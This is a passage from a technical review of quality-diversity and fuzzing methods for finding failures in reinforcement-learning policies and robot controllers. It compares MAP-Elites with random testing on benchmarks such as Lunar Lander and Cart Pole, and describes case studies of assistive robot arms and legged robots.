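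Novelty Search did best on the walker even though it does not use the return, so low returns are not the only signal that can lead a search to failures. Perhaps an unusual gait often comes just before a fall. But Novelty Search did worse than random testing on the taxi, and its results on the lander varied widely between repetitions. Mazouni and colleagues think Novelty Search depends too much on its initial population, and they recommend methods such as MAP-Elites that balance novelty against quality. MAP-Elites also outperformed random testing with all four pairs of walker descriptors they tried.

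MDPFuzz was a weak baseline in this experiment. Its developers had studied its settings for several applications, including the walker but apparently not the lander, and Mazouni and colleagues suspect that poor settings explain why it only matched random testing on the lander. They also note that it is meant for complex problems, which the taxi is not. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) cast doubt even on the tool's central idea, its statistical model, finding that the fuzzer did better without it in most cases. Random testing is therefore the more informative comparison here, although it is simpler.

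### Varied landings and similar crashes

The researchers measured the variety of failures by counting the cells that contained at least one. The difference was clear only for the lander, where MAP-Elites finished with 189% more failing cells than random testing and Novelty Search with 138% more. Both pulled ahead only after about 2,000 tests.

The number of failing cells on the lander grew almost as fast as the number of failures, which partly answers the worry about near-copies. If the additional failures had all been slight variations on a few crashes, they would have piled up in a few cells. But each cell covers just 2% of the range of each descriptor, so two landings in neighbouring cells may look almost the same to an engineer.

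On the walker, MAP-Elites found 30% more failures than random testing, but in about the same number of failing cells, so it gave the tester more examples of failure but not clearly more kinds. On the taxi, the gain in failures was smaller, and there was again no clear gain in failing cells.

MAP-Elites filled 7% more cells than random testing on the taxi and 14% more on the lander, including cells with only safe episodes. The number of failing cells on the lander rose by much more than 14%, so some of the additional failing cells may be ones that random testing also reached but where it produced only safe landings.

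The researchers also measured variety in a way that did not depend on their choice of descriptors. They took the simulator's final state from each failing episode and calculated the average distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbours. By this measure, the lander failures that MAP-Elites and Novelty Search found were up to 30% less varied than those from random testing.

The two results can both be right because they concern different moments. The descriptors record the craft's position and speed when it first touches the ground. If it touches down away from the pad, the policy still has to glide it there, and it can crash on the way. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the searches found pushes after which the craft first touches down in many different places but later hits its body on the same edge of the landscape. The fixed ground makes this more plausible, since every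 test has the same few edges.

On this reading, many of the failing cells record the same accident reached in different ways. This helps a developer see that the problem is the glide after touchdown rather than one kind of approach. But the number of failing cells would then overstate how many separate weaknesses the policy has. One repair, such as more training on gliding over that edge, might remove the failures from a large part of the archive.

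Another possible explanation, unrelated to edges, is that the distance to the nearest neighbours shrinks when a set has more points spread over the same area. For points scattered evenly in *d* dimensions, the typical gap is proportional to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of points. Tripling the number of points in three dimensions therefore reduces the gap by about 31%.

MAP-Elites found about three times as many lander failures as random testing, and the final states of its failures were up to 30% closer together. The larger number of failures could account for this entire difference if the final states vary mainly in about three of the eight numbers that describe them. Comparing random subsets of equal size would remove this effect. Without that comparison, the final states are weak evidence that the crashes MAP-Elites found were more alike.

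On the taxi, MDPFuzz's failures ended in states up to 50% farther apart than those from random testing. The same effect may have inflated this gap, because MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures and fewer points tend to lie farther apart. But its final states were also about 40% more spread out when the researchers included safe episodes, so some of the extra variety is probably real.

### How often the policy has to fail

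Every method ran 5,000 tests, and MAP-Elites found more failing inputs per test than random testing did on these small simulators and with these policies. The experiment was repeated 10 times, so this result did not come from one lucky run of the search. Each environment contributed only one policy, so the experiment does not show how the result would change with a different policy for the same task.

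The comparison also depends on failures being fairly common. "30% more than random testing" has a stable meaning only if random testing finds a reasonable number of failures. In 5,000 random tests, a policy that fails once in 100 episodes would fail about 50 times. But the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, so 5,000 random tests of a policy like that would have about a 4% chance of finding even one failure. If MAP-Elites tripled the number of failures, as it did on the lander, its chance would be about 13%, and most audits would still find no failures.

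It might not triple the number, either. A search guided by return has to find scenarios in which the policy does somewhat worse than usual, then change them until it does worse still. When training has gone well, the return is high in nearly every scenario and gives the search little guidance. The dangerous scenarios may also be isolated, surrounded by ones with excellent returns. Return may still be a good guide if performance declines gradually before a crash, but these experiments do not test that for a policy that rarely fails.

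Fixing the simulator's randomness also restricts the results to failures that occur under the chosen random seed, as Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge. A lander policy that performs well on the landscape from that seed might crash on another, and no choice of initial push would reveal this.

The count may also include failures that no policy could have avoided. The obstacles in the walker's courses are far enough apart that an ideal policy could pass them all, but the experiment does not show that an ideal policy could recover from the strongest pushes on the lander. If recovery from some of these pushes is impossible, a search for low returns will tend to collect them, and they will all count as faults.

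Running a second policy on the same scenarios, as Kang and colleagues do, would help to filter those out. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) note that most methods for testing learned policies tailor their tests to a single policy. If a developer retrains the lander and it then passes most of the old archive, those particular failures are gone, but a new search may find just as many others.

### Leaving chance in the episode

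In a 2026 journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues revisit the assumption of fixed randomness and extend the method to stochastic episodes, in which the same scenario can turn out differently each time. They again use two quality-diversity methods in three environments, and compare the methods with an existing policy-testing tool.

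Randomness causes two problems for the original procedure. The same push may fall in different cells on different runs. It may also end in a crash in three runs out of ten, and the tester must then decide whether that counts as a failure. Repeated runs help with both problems but reduce the number of scenarios the tester can try. With a budget of 5,000 episodes and 10 runs per scenario, the tester can try only 500 scenarios, which could fill at most a fifth of a 2,500-cell grid if each had one entry.

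The article examines how sensitive the method is to the number of runs per scenario. It also builds general-purpose descriptors from the varying outcomes of these runs, so a tester doesn't need to design any for the task.

Its conclusion is more modest than the first study's. In 2024 the group reported that quality-diversity search found more failures and a wider variety of them. In the later article they conclude only that it improves variety "without significantly reducing fault discovery". This returns the case for the method to their original expectation, that a tester can find more kinds of failure with little or no drop in the total. That is still worthwhile for a safety audit, but it would be a mistake to assume that the threefold gain on the deterministic lander will hold in a simulator with wind, sensor noise or other traffic.

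### Variety as a second objective

A tester can also look for varied failures without dividing behaviour into cells. *The Pursuit of Diversity* presents INDAGO-Nexus, which searches for variety as well as failure. It builds on INDAGO, an earlier tool by Matteo Biagiola and Paolo Tonella that trains a small neural network on records from the agent's training. Given a scenario's settings, the network predicts how likely the agent is to fail, and INDAGO searches for settings where that predicted likelihood is high. Because the search uses the network instead of the simulator, it can consider thousands of scenarios with little computation and run only the chosen ones.

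INDAGO-Nexus scores every candidate on its predicted chance of failure and on how far its settings are from those of the scenarios already chosen. The two goals often conflict, so the search keeps a *Pareto front*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal without losing on the other. When the front stops improving, the tool picks either the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure or the one at the "knee" of the front, which offers the best compromise. It then starts again with a new population.

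This means the tester doesn't have to choose descriptors, but it measures variety in the settings rather than in the policy's behaviour. Two very different arrangements of parked cars may lead to the same collision, and a small change in starting position may lead to a new kind of accident. MAP-Elites with behavioural descriptors sorts scenarios by what happens in them, but it has to simulate every candidate first.

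The evaluation covered three agents: one that parks a car among other parked cars, one that keeps a self-driving car on a track, and one that makes a simulated humanoid walk. To count kinds of failure, the researchers recorded the path of the vehicle, or the height of the humanoid, in every failing episode. They then grouped similar records automatically and treated each group as one kind. Over 50 runs, the median results were:

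| Agent | INDAGO-Nexus: kinds of failure | INDAGO: kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 | 5 |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 |

In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure but fewer failures overall, with a median of 10 against 14.5 for the other tool. Ranking the tools by total failures would therefore favor the one that found less variety. INDAGO-Nexus also reached its first failure sooner with all three agents, by between 18% and 67%.

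The gain in parking depended on which scenario the tool picked from the front. It found 7 kinds of failure when it picked the compromise at the knee, but only 4, fewer than the original INDAGO, when it picked the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* concludes that the knee is consistently the better choice. The results for the self-driving car do not really support this, because there the tool found 6 kinds when it picked the most likely failure and 5.5 when it picked the knee. That difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

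The self-driving car results also illustrate that variety in the settings is only loosely tied to variety in behaviour. The researchers measured how evenly the failures were spread over groups of similar settings and over groups of similar paths. INDAGO-Nexus scored slightly lower than INDAGO on settings (57 against 62) but about twice as high on paths (72 against 34). It found more varied ways of leaving the track, although the tracks themselves were no more varied. This improvement is hard to attribute to the goal of varied settings, and it gives some support to the behavioural descriptors that MAP-Elites can use.

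The study did not include MAP-Elites or random testing, so its results cannot show which of the two approaches to variety is better. INDAGO-Nexus may have an advantage when a policy rarely fails. Like the predictor that Uesato and colleagues built, its network learns from failures during the policy's training, and its search starts from the scenarios in which those failures occurred. With the humanoid, however, it found a median of one failure per run and the original INDAGO found two, which left little variety for either tool to find.

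## Independent comparisons with random testing and fuzzing

In July 2026, two research groups not involved in proposing MAP-Elites for policy testing published studies comparing it with random testing. Both also tested several *fuzzers*, programs that make small random changes to earlier test inputs and keep the promising ones. MAP-Elites did better on some tasks and by some measures, but neither study reproduced the consistent lead over random testing that the original proposers had reported.

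### Waiting for the first failure

Lin and colleagues studied policies that seldom fail. For each task, they repeated training until they had a policy that failed at least once, but fewer than 500 times, in 100,000 random tests. They then ran each testing method until it found its first failure, and averaged the number of tests over 20 runs.

Two of their tasks were Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. In a third, Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The fourth, Humanoid, uses a simulated walking robot, and a scenario is a set of 47 small disturbances to the robot's starting pose and speeds.

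| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Mean tests to first failure: MAP-Elites | Mean tests to first failure: random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 1,617 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 567 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 656 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,789 | 1,261 |

MAP-Elites took more than three times as long as random testing on Cart Pole and less than a third as long on Mountain Car.

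The researchers' own method beat both on all four tasks. The tester says in advance where the task looks hardest, such as the highest starting speeds in Cart Pole, and the method spreads tests evenly while trying those places first. It does not use the return. It needed 63 tests on Cart Pole and 70 on Lunar Lander, about an eighth of what random testing needed. On Mountain Car, the failures were not quite where the task looked hardest, but the method still needed only 444 tests. An auditor should probably try the obviously hard scenarios before running any search.

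### When low returns don't lead to failures

Lin and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how the return varies across scenarios. In Cart Pole, the policy earns one point for every step the pole stays up, and a test ends in success after 500 steps. Every successful episode therefore returns 500, whether the pole hardly moved or nearly fell. When two successful scenarios fall in the same cell, MAP-Elites cannot use the return to select the one closer to failure.

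A search without guidance can do worse than random testing because mutated scenarios stay close to their parents. If the policy succeeds in all the early scenarios, many later tests fall in the same safe regions, whereas random tests don't depend on earlier ones and can still reach dangerous regions.

On Lunar Lander, the returns of successful episodes differ, but they are partly misleading because some moderate pushes lead to safe landings with low returns, while the failures lie in one corner of the range of pushes. On Humanoid, some failures are close to scenarios with middling returns, but scenarios with high returns also surround these failures.

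Mountain Car is the favourable case for a search guided by falling returns. The car loses one point per step, so the return measures how long it takes to reach the goal, which is also what the oracle checks. Scenarios with low returns surround the failures, so the search reaches the failures by moving towards lower returns.

Uninformative rewards have also hampered other kinds of guided testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* repeated an earlier study in which a learning agent searched for collisions, and found that the agent did no better than random test generation. One suspected cause was a reward whose components gave the agent contradictory feedback. After the researchers redesigned the agent to remove this and another suspected cause, it outperformed random search.

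MAP-Elites allows a similar fix because the tester chooses the score. On Cart Pole, the score could be the pole's largest tilt during the episode, which would distinguish a near-fall from an easy success.

### A region the search missed

Lin and colleagues also had each method generate 10,000 tests and plotted where they fell. On Cart Pole, MAP-Elites found many failures, but none of those that occur when the cart starts at rest at the left edge of its permitted range (position −0.9). They think more tests would not easily have helped, because once the search finds a failure, it concentrates on mutating it.

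For an audit, this gap is more worrying than a slow start, because a developer who saw the results of that run would find plenty of failures, fix them, and have no reason to suspect the left edge. However, the plot shows only the run, out of 20, in which the method reached its first failure soonest, so it is unclear how often the gap would recur.

The researchers measured how widely the tests were spread by estimating the tests' entropy, which is higher when each test is farther from its nearest neighbours. On Cart Pole, the entropy was −4.35 for the MAP-Elites tests and 0.21 for the random ones. Entropy is a logarithmic measure, so the MAP-Elites tests occupied roughly a hundredth of the volume that the random tests did. On Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, they occupied about a third of the random tests' volume.

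These figures describe the scenario settings, while MAP-Elites is designed to find a range of policy behaviors. Low entropy is therefore not necessarily a flaw in the search, although on Cart Pole it coincided with missed failures.

### How much the averages can bear

Each significance test in this comparison is between the researchers' own method and one of the others. None is between MAP-Elites and random testing, so readers can judge the table's differences between those two only by their size.

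Some of the differences are small compared with the noise. The standard deviation of the wait for a rare event is about equal to its mean, so the mean of 20 random-testing runs has a typical error of about 22%. At the Humanoid policy's rate of 112 failures in 100,000 tests, the average wait should be 893 tests, but the 20 random-testing runs averaged 1,261. The gap between 567 and 533 on Lunar Lander is well within this error, so it is not evidence of a real difference.

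A few very long runs also strongly affect the averages. The longest MAP-Elites run on Humanoid took 7,992 tests and accounts for 400 of the mean of 1,789. Lin and colleagues report how often each method needed more tests than their own in pairs of individual runs. On Humanoid, random testing needed more in 75% of pairs and MAP-Elites in 59%, so a typical MAP-Elites run may have been quicker than a typical random testing run. On Cart Pole, each needed more in 89% of pairs, even though their means differ by a factor of three.

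MAP-Elites' random start could explain this. In the original experiments, its first 1,000 tests were random. If Lin and colleagues kept that number, about 90% of the Cart Pole runs would have found a failure before the guided search began, and the remaining few would account for the high mean. On Lunar Lander, about 80% would have done so, and we could conclude very little about guided search from the near-tie there.

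The settings may also have put MAP-Elites at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues could copy the Lunar Lander settings from the proposers' code, but they derived the settings for the other three tasks by analogy with the taxi game. The taxi game's descriptors count the actions before a pick-up and before a drop-off, and pole balancing has no obvious counterpart to either.

### Checking that a scenario can be solved

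Comparisons like these also depend on how the researchers rule out scenarios that no policy could pass.

The original paper on the fuzzer *MDPFuzz* (2021) keeps its changes within the range of states the task allows and asserts that every resulting scenario is therefore solvable. But a permitted starting state can still be unsolvable, and researchers do not always agree on which ones are. Kang and colleagues regard a Mountain Car start at the bottom of the valley with no speed as invalid. Lin and colleagues treat almost the same start as the hardest valid scenario, and they checked that a policy can pass it.

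Running another policy is more convincing than either assertion. Lin and colleagues published three extra policies, for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, that others can use to confirm that the failures were avoidable. Kang and colleagues used second policies for their check, which never failed in random tests on the two simpler tasks and failed 2.5% of the time on the driving task.

If the second policy succeeds, the scenario was solvable. If both policies fail, the scenario may be impossible or the policies may share a weakness, and the check discards the scenario in either case. This could put guided searches at a particular disadvantage, since they target hard scenarios, where the second policy is more likely to fail too.

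Using more policies reduces the problem. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) runs each scenario with a set of policies. A scenario's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail. For example, a scenario that four out of five policies fail scores 0.8. The method then keeps the highest-scoring scenario in each cell of a grid, as MAP-Elites would, to build a set of tests that developers can reuse on new policies.

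*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a broader rule, under which a policy has a bug if another policy does better. This rule would also catch episodes in which the policy succeeds but performs poorly.

Even without a second policy, a tester can sometimes show that a failure was avoidable. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares a scenario with an easier version of itself. Suppose a walking robot crosses a course with three pits but falls when flat ground replaces one of them. If the change really makes the course easier, the fall was avoidable. Testers call this metamorphic testing, and *Gimitest* supports it. The method works only where the tester can say which of two scenarios is easier, and it misses a failure if the policy also fails the harder versions of that scenario.

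### Crashes per hour and crashes per test

Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. They tested one policy each for Mountain Car, Bipedal Walker and the driving simulator CARLA. These policies failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests, respectively. The researchers call their version of the proposers' quality-diversity approach QDFuzz.

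| Task | Method | Tests run | Share that crashed | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | QDFuzz | 453,012 | 1.20% | 5,455 |
| Mountain Car | Random testing | 626,885 | 0.91% | 5,731 |
| Bipedal Walker | QDFuzz | 131,919 | 5.56% | 7,330 |
| Bipedal Walker | Random testing | 444,764 | 1.81% | 8,026 |
| CARLA | QDFuzz | 2,175 | 9.02% | 195 |
| CARLA | Random testing | 2,377 | 6.61% | 157 |

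On the walker, a QDFuzz test was three times as likely to end in a crash as a random one. Random testing still found more crashes in total, because it ran more than three times as many tests in the same 12 hours.

That difference in speed probably comes from the software rather than the method. Looking up a cell in a grid takes almost no computation, and MAP-Elites and random testing took nearly the same time per test on three of Lin and colleagues' four tasks. The two methods also ran at similar speeds here in CARLA, where each test takes about 20 seconds. Realistic simulators tend to be slow, so crashes per test is the more useful figure for most serious audits.

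The final totals also don't show how the lead changed during the run. Kang and colleagues report the area under the curve of crashes found over time, which is proportional to the cumulative count averaged over the run. On the walker, this area was 12% higher for QDFuzz than for random testing, although QDFuzz finished 9% behind. QDFuzz must have been ahead for much of the run before it began finding crashes more slowly, so a tester with only an hour or two might have preferred it.

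For QDFuzz, the CARLA results are weak evidence for Kang and colleagues' conclusion that guidance becomes critical as tasks get more complex. QDFuzz led random testing by 38 crashes, but its crash count had a standard deviation of about 133 across the five runs, or 68% of the mean. In their own statistical analysis, Kang and colleagues found no significant difference in crash counts between the two methods.

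### Kinds of crash, overlap and retraining

Since MAP-Elites aims at variety, it might have justified itself by finding more kinds of crash. To count them, Kang and colleagues used a measure from *The Pursuit of Diversity*, which groups similar crash trajectories automatically. The average number of groups was:

| Task | QDFuzz | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.4 | 15.8 |
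| CARLA | 4.2 | 6.2 |

QDFuzz had no clear advantage on any task. The groups seem to reflect different kinds of failure. When the researchers examined four of the walker's crashes, the two from one group were forward falls and the two from another were backward falls. But the measure is coarse, and many of the study's results are exactly 2. That appears to be the smallest number of groups the procedure can return, so a 2 may mean only that the procedure found no clear structure.

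The starting scenarios that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods. Kang and colleagues infer that each method finds crashes the others miss, and recommend combining several.

Combining methods is sensible, but low overlap between the crashes they find is weak evidence for it. The walker has about a billion possible courses, of which perhaps 19 million make this policy crash. Two runs of random testing that each found 8,000 of those would share only about three. A fair comparison would need the overlap between two runs of the same method, or between groups of similar crashes.

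Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes have a good deal in common. They trained programs to warn of a coming crash from the last 25 steps before it. A program trained only on QDFuzz's crashes classified episodes from the other methods with 93.5% to 99.7% accuracy. (A robot that is about to fall may look much the same whatever tripped it.)

The retraining experiment matters more for safety. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the walker policy on the crashes QDFuzz had found, then tested the new policy for another 12 hours with each method. QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, the largest reduction for any method rerun on a policy fine-tuned on its own crashes. But random testing found 15% more crashes, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. A developer who reran only QDFuzz would have concluded that the policy had become safer.

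### The replication of MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three of Kang and colleagues' tasks, with 5,861 on Mountain Car, 11,945 on the walker and 291 in CARLA. They chose an updated version of the tool in response to the replication study.

MDPFuzz keeps mutated scenarios that lower the return, as well as those that its statistical model rates as unfamiliar. Mazouni and colleagues compared it with a simpler fuzzer that uses only the return. They first had to repair the published MDPFuzz code. In one task, it stored scenarios in a way that let the simulation overwrite them, so later tests started from the end of an earlier episode. With the bugs fixed, the simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks.

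They then rewrote both versions from scratch and tried them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The simpler one found at least as many failures on every task, and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The statistical model also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so following low returns often helps. The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods found about the same number of failures. To find out why, the researchers ran the policy on four million evenly spaced pushes. It failed on about 0.5% of them, and the failures were clustered, which should have helped the fuzzers. The researchers did not explain why the three methods still performed about the same.

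### Finding one failure and finding many

The lander result is puzzling because MAP-Elites roughly tripled the number of failures on the same task, also with 5,000 tests and a policy from the same public collection. The difference may come from how each method handles failures. MDPFuzz records a failure it finds by mutation but does not mutate it further. MAP-Elites stores the failure as the elite of its cell, where it can be a parent many times. If failures are close together, many of its mutated copies will fail too.

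At a failure rate of 0.5%, the 1,000 random tests that start a MAP-Elites run will find about five failures, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. The guided search in Mazouni and colleagues' lander experiment therefore almost certainly began with failures it could copy. Lin and colleagues stopped measuring at the first failure, just when MAP-Elites would have begun to benefit. They note that many of these methods are good at finding clustered failures, and that their measure does not reflect this.

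On this reading, the two sets of results are compatible. MAP-Elites is good at generating more failures from those it has already found, but it finds a first failure faster than random testing only where the return guides the search towards one, as on Mountain Car.

The results for variety also conflict less than they seem to. The proposers found a clear gain in failing cells only on the lander, which Kang and colleagues did not test. Both groups tested the walker, and both found that guided search produced more failures per test than random testing but no clear increase in the number of kinds of failure.

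An auditor who accepts this explanation could lengthen the opening random stage. The random tests also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the auditor draws them from the distribution the machine will face. The auditor could then start the MAP-Elites search from every failure found so far, including any from deliberately hard scenarios. Continuing some random tests during the search could reveal failures like those at the left edge of Cart Pole.

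## Case studies of robots and game-playing agents

The benchmark comparisons mostly counted failures. Audits of particular systems describe the failures in more detail, which makes it easier to judge whether a good average had hidden them. They also give some idea of whether the grid helped, or whether any search that reported its worst episodes would have done as well.

### A robot arm that guesses what its user wants

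Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a joystick program that helps a person steer a robot arm to one of the bottles on a table. The program estimates the probability that each bottle is the person's target, updates these estimates as the person steers, and adds its own motion towards the likely target.

This program, hindsight optimisation, is a planner that computes each movement from a hand-written cost function, so the case is not an audit of a learned policy. MAP-Elites would have searched in the same way if the controller had been a neural network, but the diagnosis that followed would have been harder.

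Nine numbers define a scenario with two bottles. Four are the bottles' coordinates, within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres, and five are the sideways shifts of the simulated user's waypoints. The simulated user pushes towards the next waypoint, and pushes harder when it is farther away. This imitates people in pilot tests, who pushed hard to correct the robot and then eased off. A run ends when the arm reaches the correct bottle or after 10 seconds, and the search looks for scenarios with the longest run times.

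Two of the three grids had the same axes: the distance between the wanted bottle and its nearest neighbour, and the overall deviation of the user's path from a straight line. One of these had two bottles on the table and the other had three. The third grid replaced the deviation with a statistical estimate of the user's rationality, meaning how reliably the joystick inputs pointed at the wanted bottle.

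MAP-Elites filled more of every grid than random (Monte Carlo) testing or CMA-ES, the ordinary optimiser in the comparison. The researchers also calculated the *QD-score*, which adds up the elites' times over the whole grid and counts an empty cell as zero, and averaged it over five runs of 10,000 scenarios. Dividing it by the number of filled cells gives the average time of an elite, shown here in brackets:

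| Grid | Random testing | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 3,464 (6.2 s) | 4,540 (7.3 s) | 10,128 (6.4 s) |
| Distance and deviation, two bottles | 7,782 (6.4 s) | 7,422 (7.6 s) | 11,216 (7.1 s) |
| Distance and deviation, three bottles | 7,586 (7.2 s) | 7,265 (8.4 s) | 11,204 (7.8 s) |

MAP-Elites had the highest score on every grid, but the elites CMA-ES found were slower on average. Most of MAP-Elites' lead therefore came from filling more cells, which is hard for random testing because of behaviour space distortion. A tester who only wanted very slow runs could have used CMA-ES.

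### Two bottles in a column

Many of the timeouts were unsurprising, because the arm went to the wrong bottle when the simulated user steered badly. But the archive also contained timeouts at the other end of the deviation axis, where the user steered almost perfectly.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed these elites to see what had happened. In one, two bottles stood one close behind the other as seen from the arm. The arm stopped at the nearer bottle and stayed there until time ran out, although the user kept steering towards the farther one.

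They then read the program's published code and traced the problem to two causes. The first was the cost function. The cost is constant when the arm is far from a bottle, but within a fixed distance it is smaller and keeps falling as the arm gets closer. This can help a user line up the gripper, but it also gives the nearby bottle a much lower cost than the one behind it, so the program infers with near certainty that the user wants the nearby one.

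The second was how the simulated user pushed. The arm's motion is the sum of the user's command and the program's own. Near a waypoint the user pushes only gently, so the program's pull towards the nearer bottle cancels the push.

The researchers' tests supported both explanations. Without the falling part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle, both in this scenario and in one where a badly steering user had sent it to the wrong bottle. With the original cost function, this scenario's simulated user could not get the arm to the right bottle, but a user who pushed as hard as possible could free it. A real person would therefore always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to work against the robot to do it.

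A failure like this could still be an artifact of the simulator, so the researchers reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm, with a person at the joystick. The replays show that the failures can happen on real hardware, but they don't measure how often. Nikolaidis later reported that the group had redesigned the cost function to prevent the failures.

The program's good average performance probably hid this failure. The researchers chose the program because it had worked robustly in many environments, and it had made grasping tasks more efficient in earlier tests. But they did not measure how often it failed with real users, so that average is unknown.

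The researchers found the failure largely because of the grid. Every timeout scores 10 seconds, so a list of the slowest runs would have given them no reason to look at this one before the many caused by clumsy steering. On the grid, it appeared where an engineer would expect the arm to succeed. The researchers saw in the replay that the bottles were in line, which neither axis measures, and suggested adding alignment as a descriptor in a later search.

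### Collisions on an axis of their own

The same study compared hindsight optimisation with linear policy blending, a simpler controller that moves the arm by a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. This time the table held one bottle with an obstacle in front of it. The grid had a third, binary descriptor that recorded whether the arm hit the obstacle.

The third descriptor was important because the score was still the time to completion and a collision ended the run, so many collisions would have counted as quick runs. Without it, slow but harmless runs could have replaced them in the archive. Giving collisions their own half of the grid kept them there even though the search was not optimizing for them.

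For the blending controller, the collision half of the archive filled up and included cases where the user steered almost perfectly. If the user steers round one side of the obstacle and the robot would go round the other, both paths are safe, but their average can run into it. An earlier theoretical analysis had predicted this danger. For hindsight optimisation, that half stayed nearly empty, and the researchers attributed the few collisions to simulator delays.

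### Predicting a scenario before simulating it

The joystick task takes only a few seconds per run. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) also tested a task that takes a couple of minutes to simulate. A person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the arm predicts where the person is going so that it can go elsewhere. At two minutes each, 10,000 simulations run one after another would take about two weeks.

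To need fewer of them, the researchers trained a *surrogate model*, a neural network that predicts how a scenario will turn out. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Run a quality-diversity search using only the network's predictions, which fills a provisional archive.
2. Simulate a selection of the scenarios in that archive, and place each one in the real archive according to what actually happened.
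3. Add the results to the training data, retrain the network, and begin a new provisional archive.

The network first predicts which parts of the workspace the arm and the person will occupy, then uses that prediction to predict the completion time and the descriptors. Its predictions are often wrong at first, so the search selects scenarios that look bad only because of the network's errors. Simulating those scenarios produces the data needed to correct the errors.

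Even after training, only 2% to 4% of predictions matched the exact cell, and the average miss was about 6 to 11 cells. These errors do not harm the final archive, because every scenario in it has been simulated. The predictions are used only to choose which scenarios to simulate, so an auditor should not treat the provisional archive as evidence about the robot.

On the joystick task with two bottles, the highest possible QD-score is 25,000, for a timeout in each of the 2,500 cells. After 10,000 simulations the scores were:

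| Method | QD-score |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 9,647 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 |
| CMA-MAE with the surrogate model | 21,043 |
| Surrogate model with a gradient-based search | 21,400 |

About two thirds of the improvement from MAP-Elites to CMA-MAE with a surrogate came from CMA-MAE itself. CMA-MAE is a relative of MAP-Elites that uses CMA-ES to choose its steps and is designed for large regions where every scenario gets the same score, as timeouts do. Each cell has a threshold, and the reward for a new scenario is the amount by which its score exceeds that threshold. The threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards the new score. The reward is therefore 10 points for the first timeout in a cell, 9 for the second and 8.1 for the third. This gradual decline gives the search time to explore a productive region but slowly pushes it towards cells it has visited less.

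The surrogate reduced total computing time only on the package task. On the joystick task, training and running the network took more time than it saved on simulations. The surrogate also didn't always improve the archive. On one of the two grids for the package task, neither surrogate method did significantly better than plain MAP-Elites.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis had observed that, under the joystick program, the arm worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user steered almost perfectly. With the better search, Bhatt and colleagues found timeouts in that part of the grid, where their own run of MAP-Elites had found none. The earlier good results there were therefore partly due to a less effective search.

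In a later review, Nikolaidis describes an archive for the same task that has no timeouts once the objects are farther apart than some threshold. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the new timeouts all occur at distances below that threshold.

On the package task, one descriptor was the highest probability that the arm gave to a wrong guess about the person's goal. This let the researchers look for delays with other causes. In one such scenario, the probability never rose above 0.3, but the arm still lost a lot of time because its straight path took it close to its joint limits and it had to plan a new route. In another scenario, the probability reached 0.9 with little effect on the total time. The grid also helped here by separating cases that a ranking by completion time would have mixed together.

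The arm in this task is also controlled by a planner, and the evidence that it performs well on average is again indirect. Bhatt and colleagues decided against a user study partly because the failures are so rare that they would have needed very many participants. Instead, they recreated four scenarios on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. Such checks are necessary because some of the failures the search found came from bugs. For example, small errors in the file describing the robot kept the simulated arm from reaching some packages that the real arm could reach.

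### Ground that defeats a walking robot

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* audits learned policies in simulation for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the Cassie policy on hand-crafted ground such as stairs, slopes and scattered obstacles.

The policy receives measurements of the ground around the robot and has to move the robot across a 16-metre patch while keeping it facing its goal. A scenario is the shape of the ground, made from eight overlapping bumps or hollows, each up to 25 centimetres high or deep. Eight numbers set the position, width, steepness, rotation and height of each bump or hollow, so a scenario is described by 64 numbers.

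For Cassie, the descriptors record what kind of trouble the robot had. The simulator penalizes the robot separately for errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning speed, for putting a foot down too hard, and for stumbling against a vertical surface. Each of these five penalties has an axis for its share of the total, divided into ten intervals. A sixth axis records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground, which ends the run.

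This gives 200,000 cells, but terrains can fill only about 3,500 of them because the five shares must add up to one. The search filled 930 cells after roughly four million simulated runs, which took eight hours on two consumer graphics cards. In 598 of the 930, the pelvis hit the ground at least once. The search for ANYmal, which used slightly different axes, produced 1,129 terrains.

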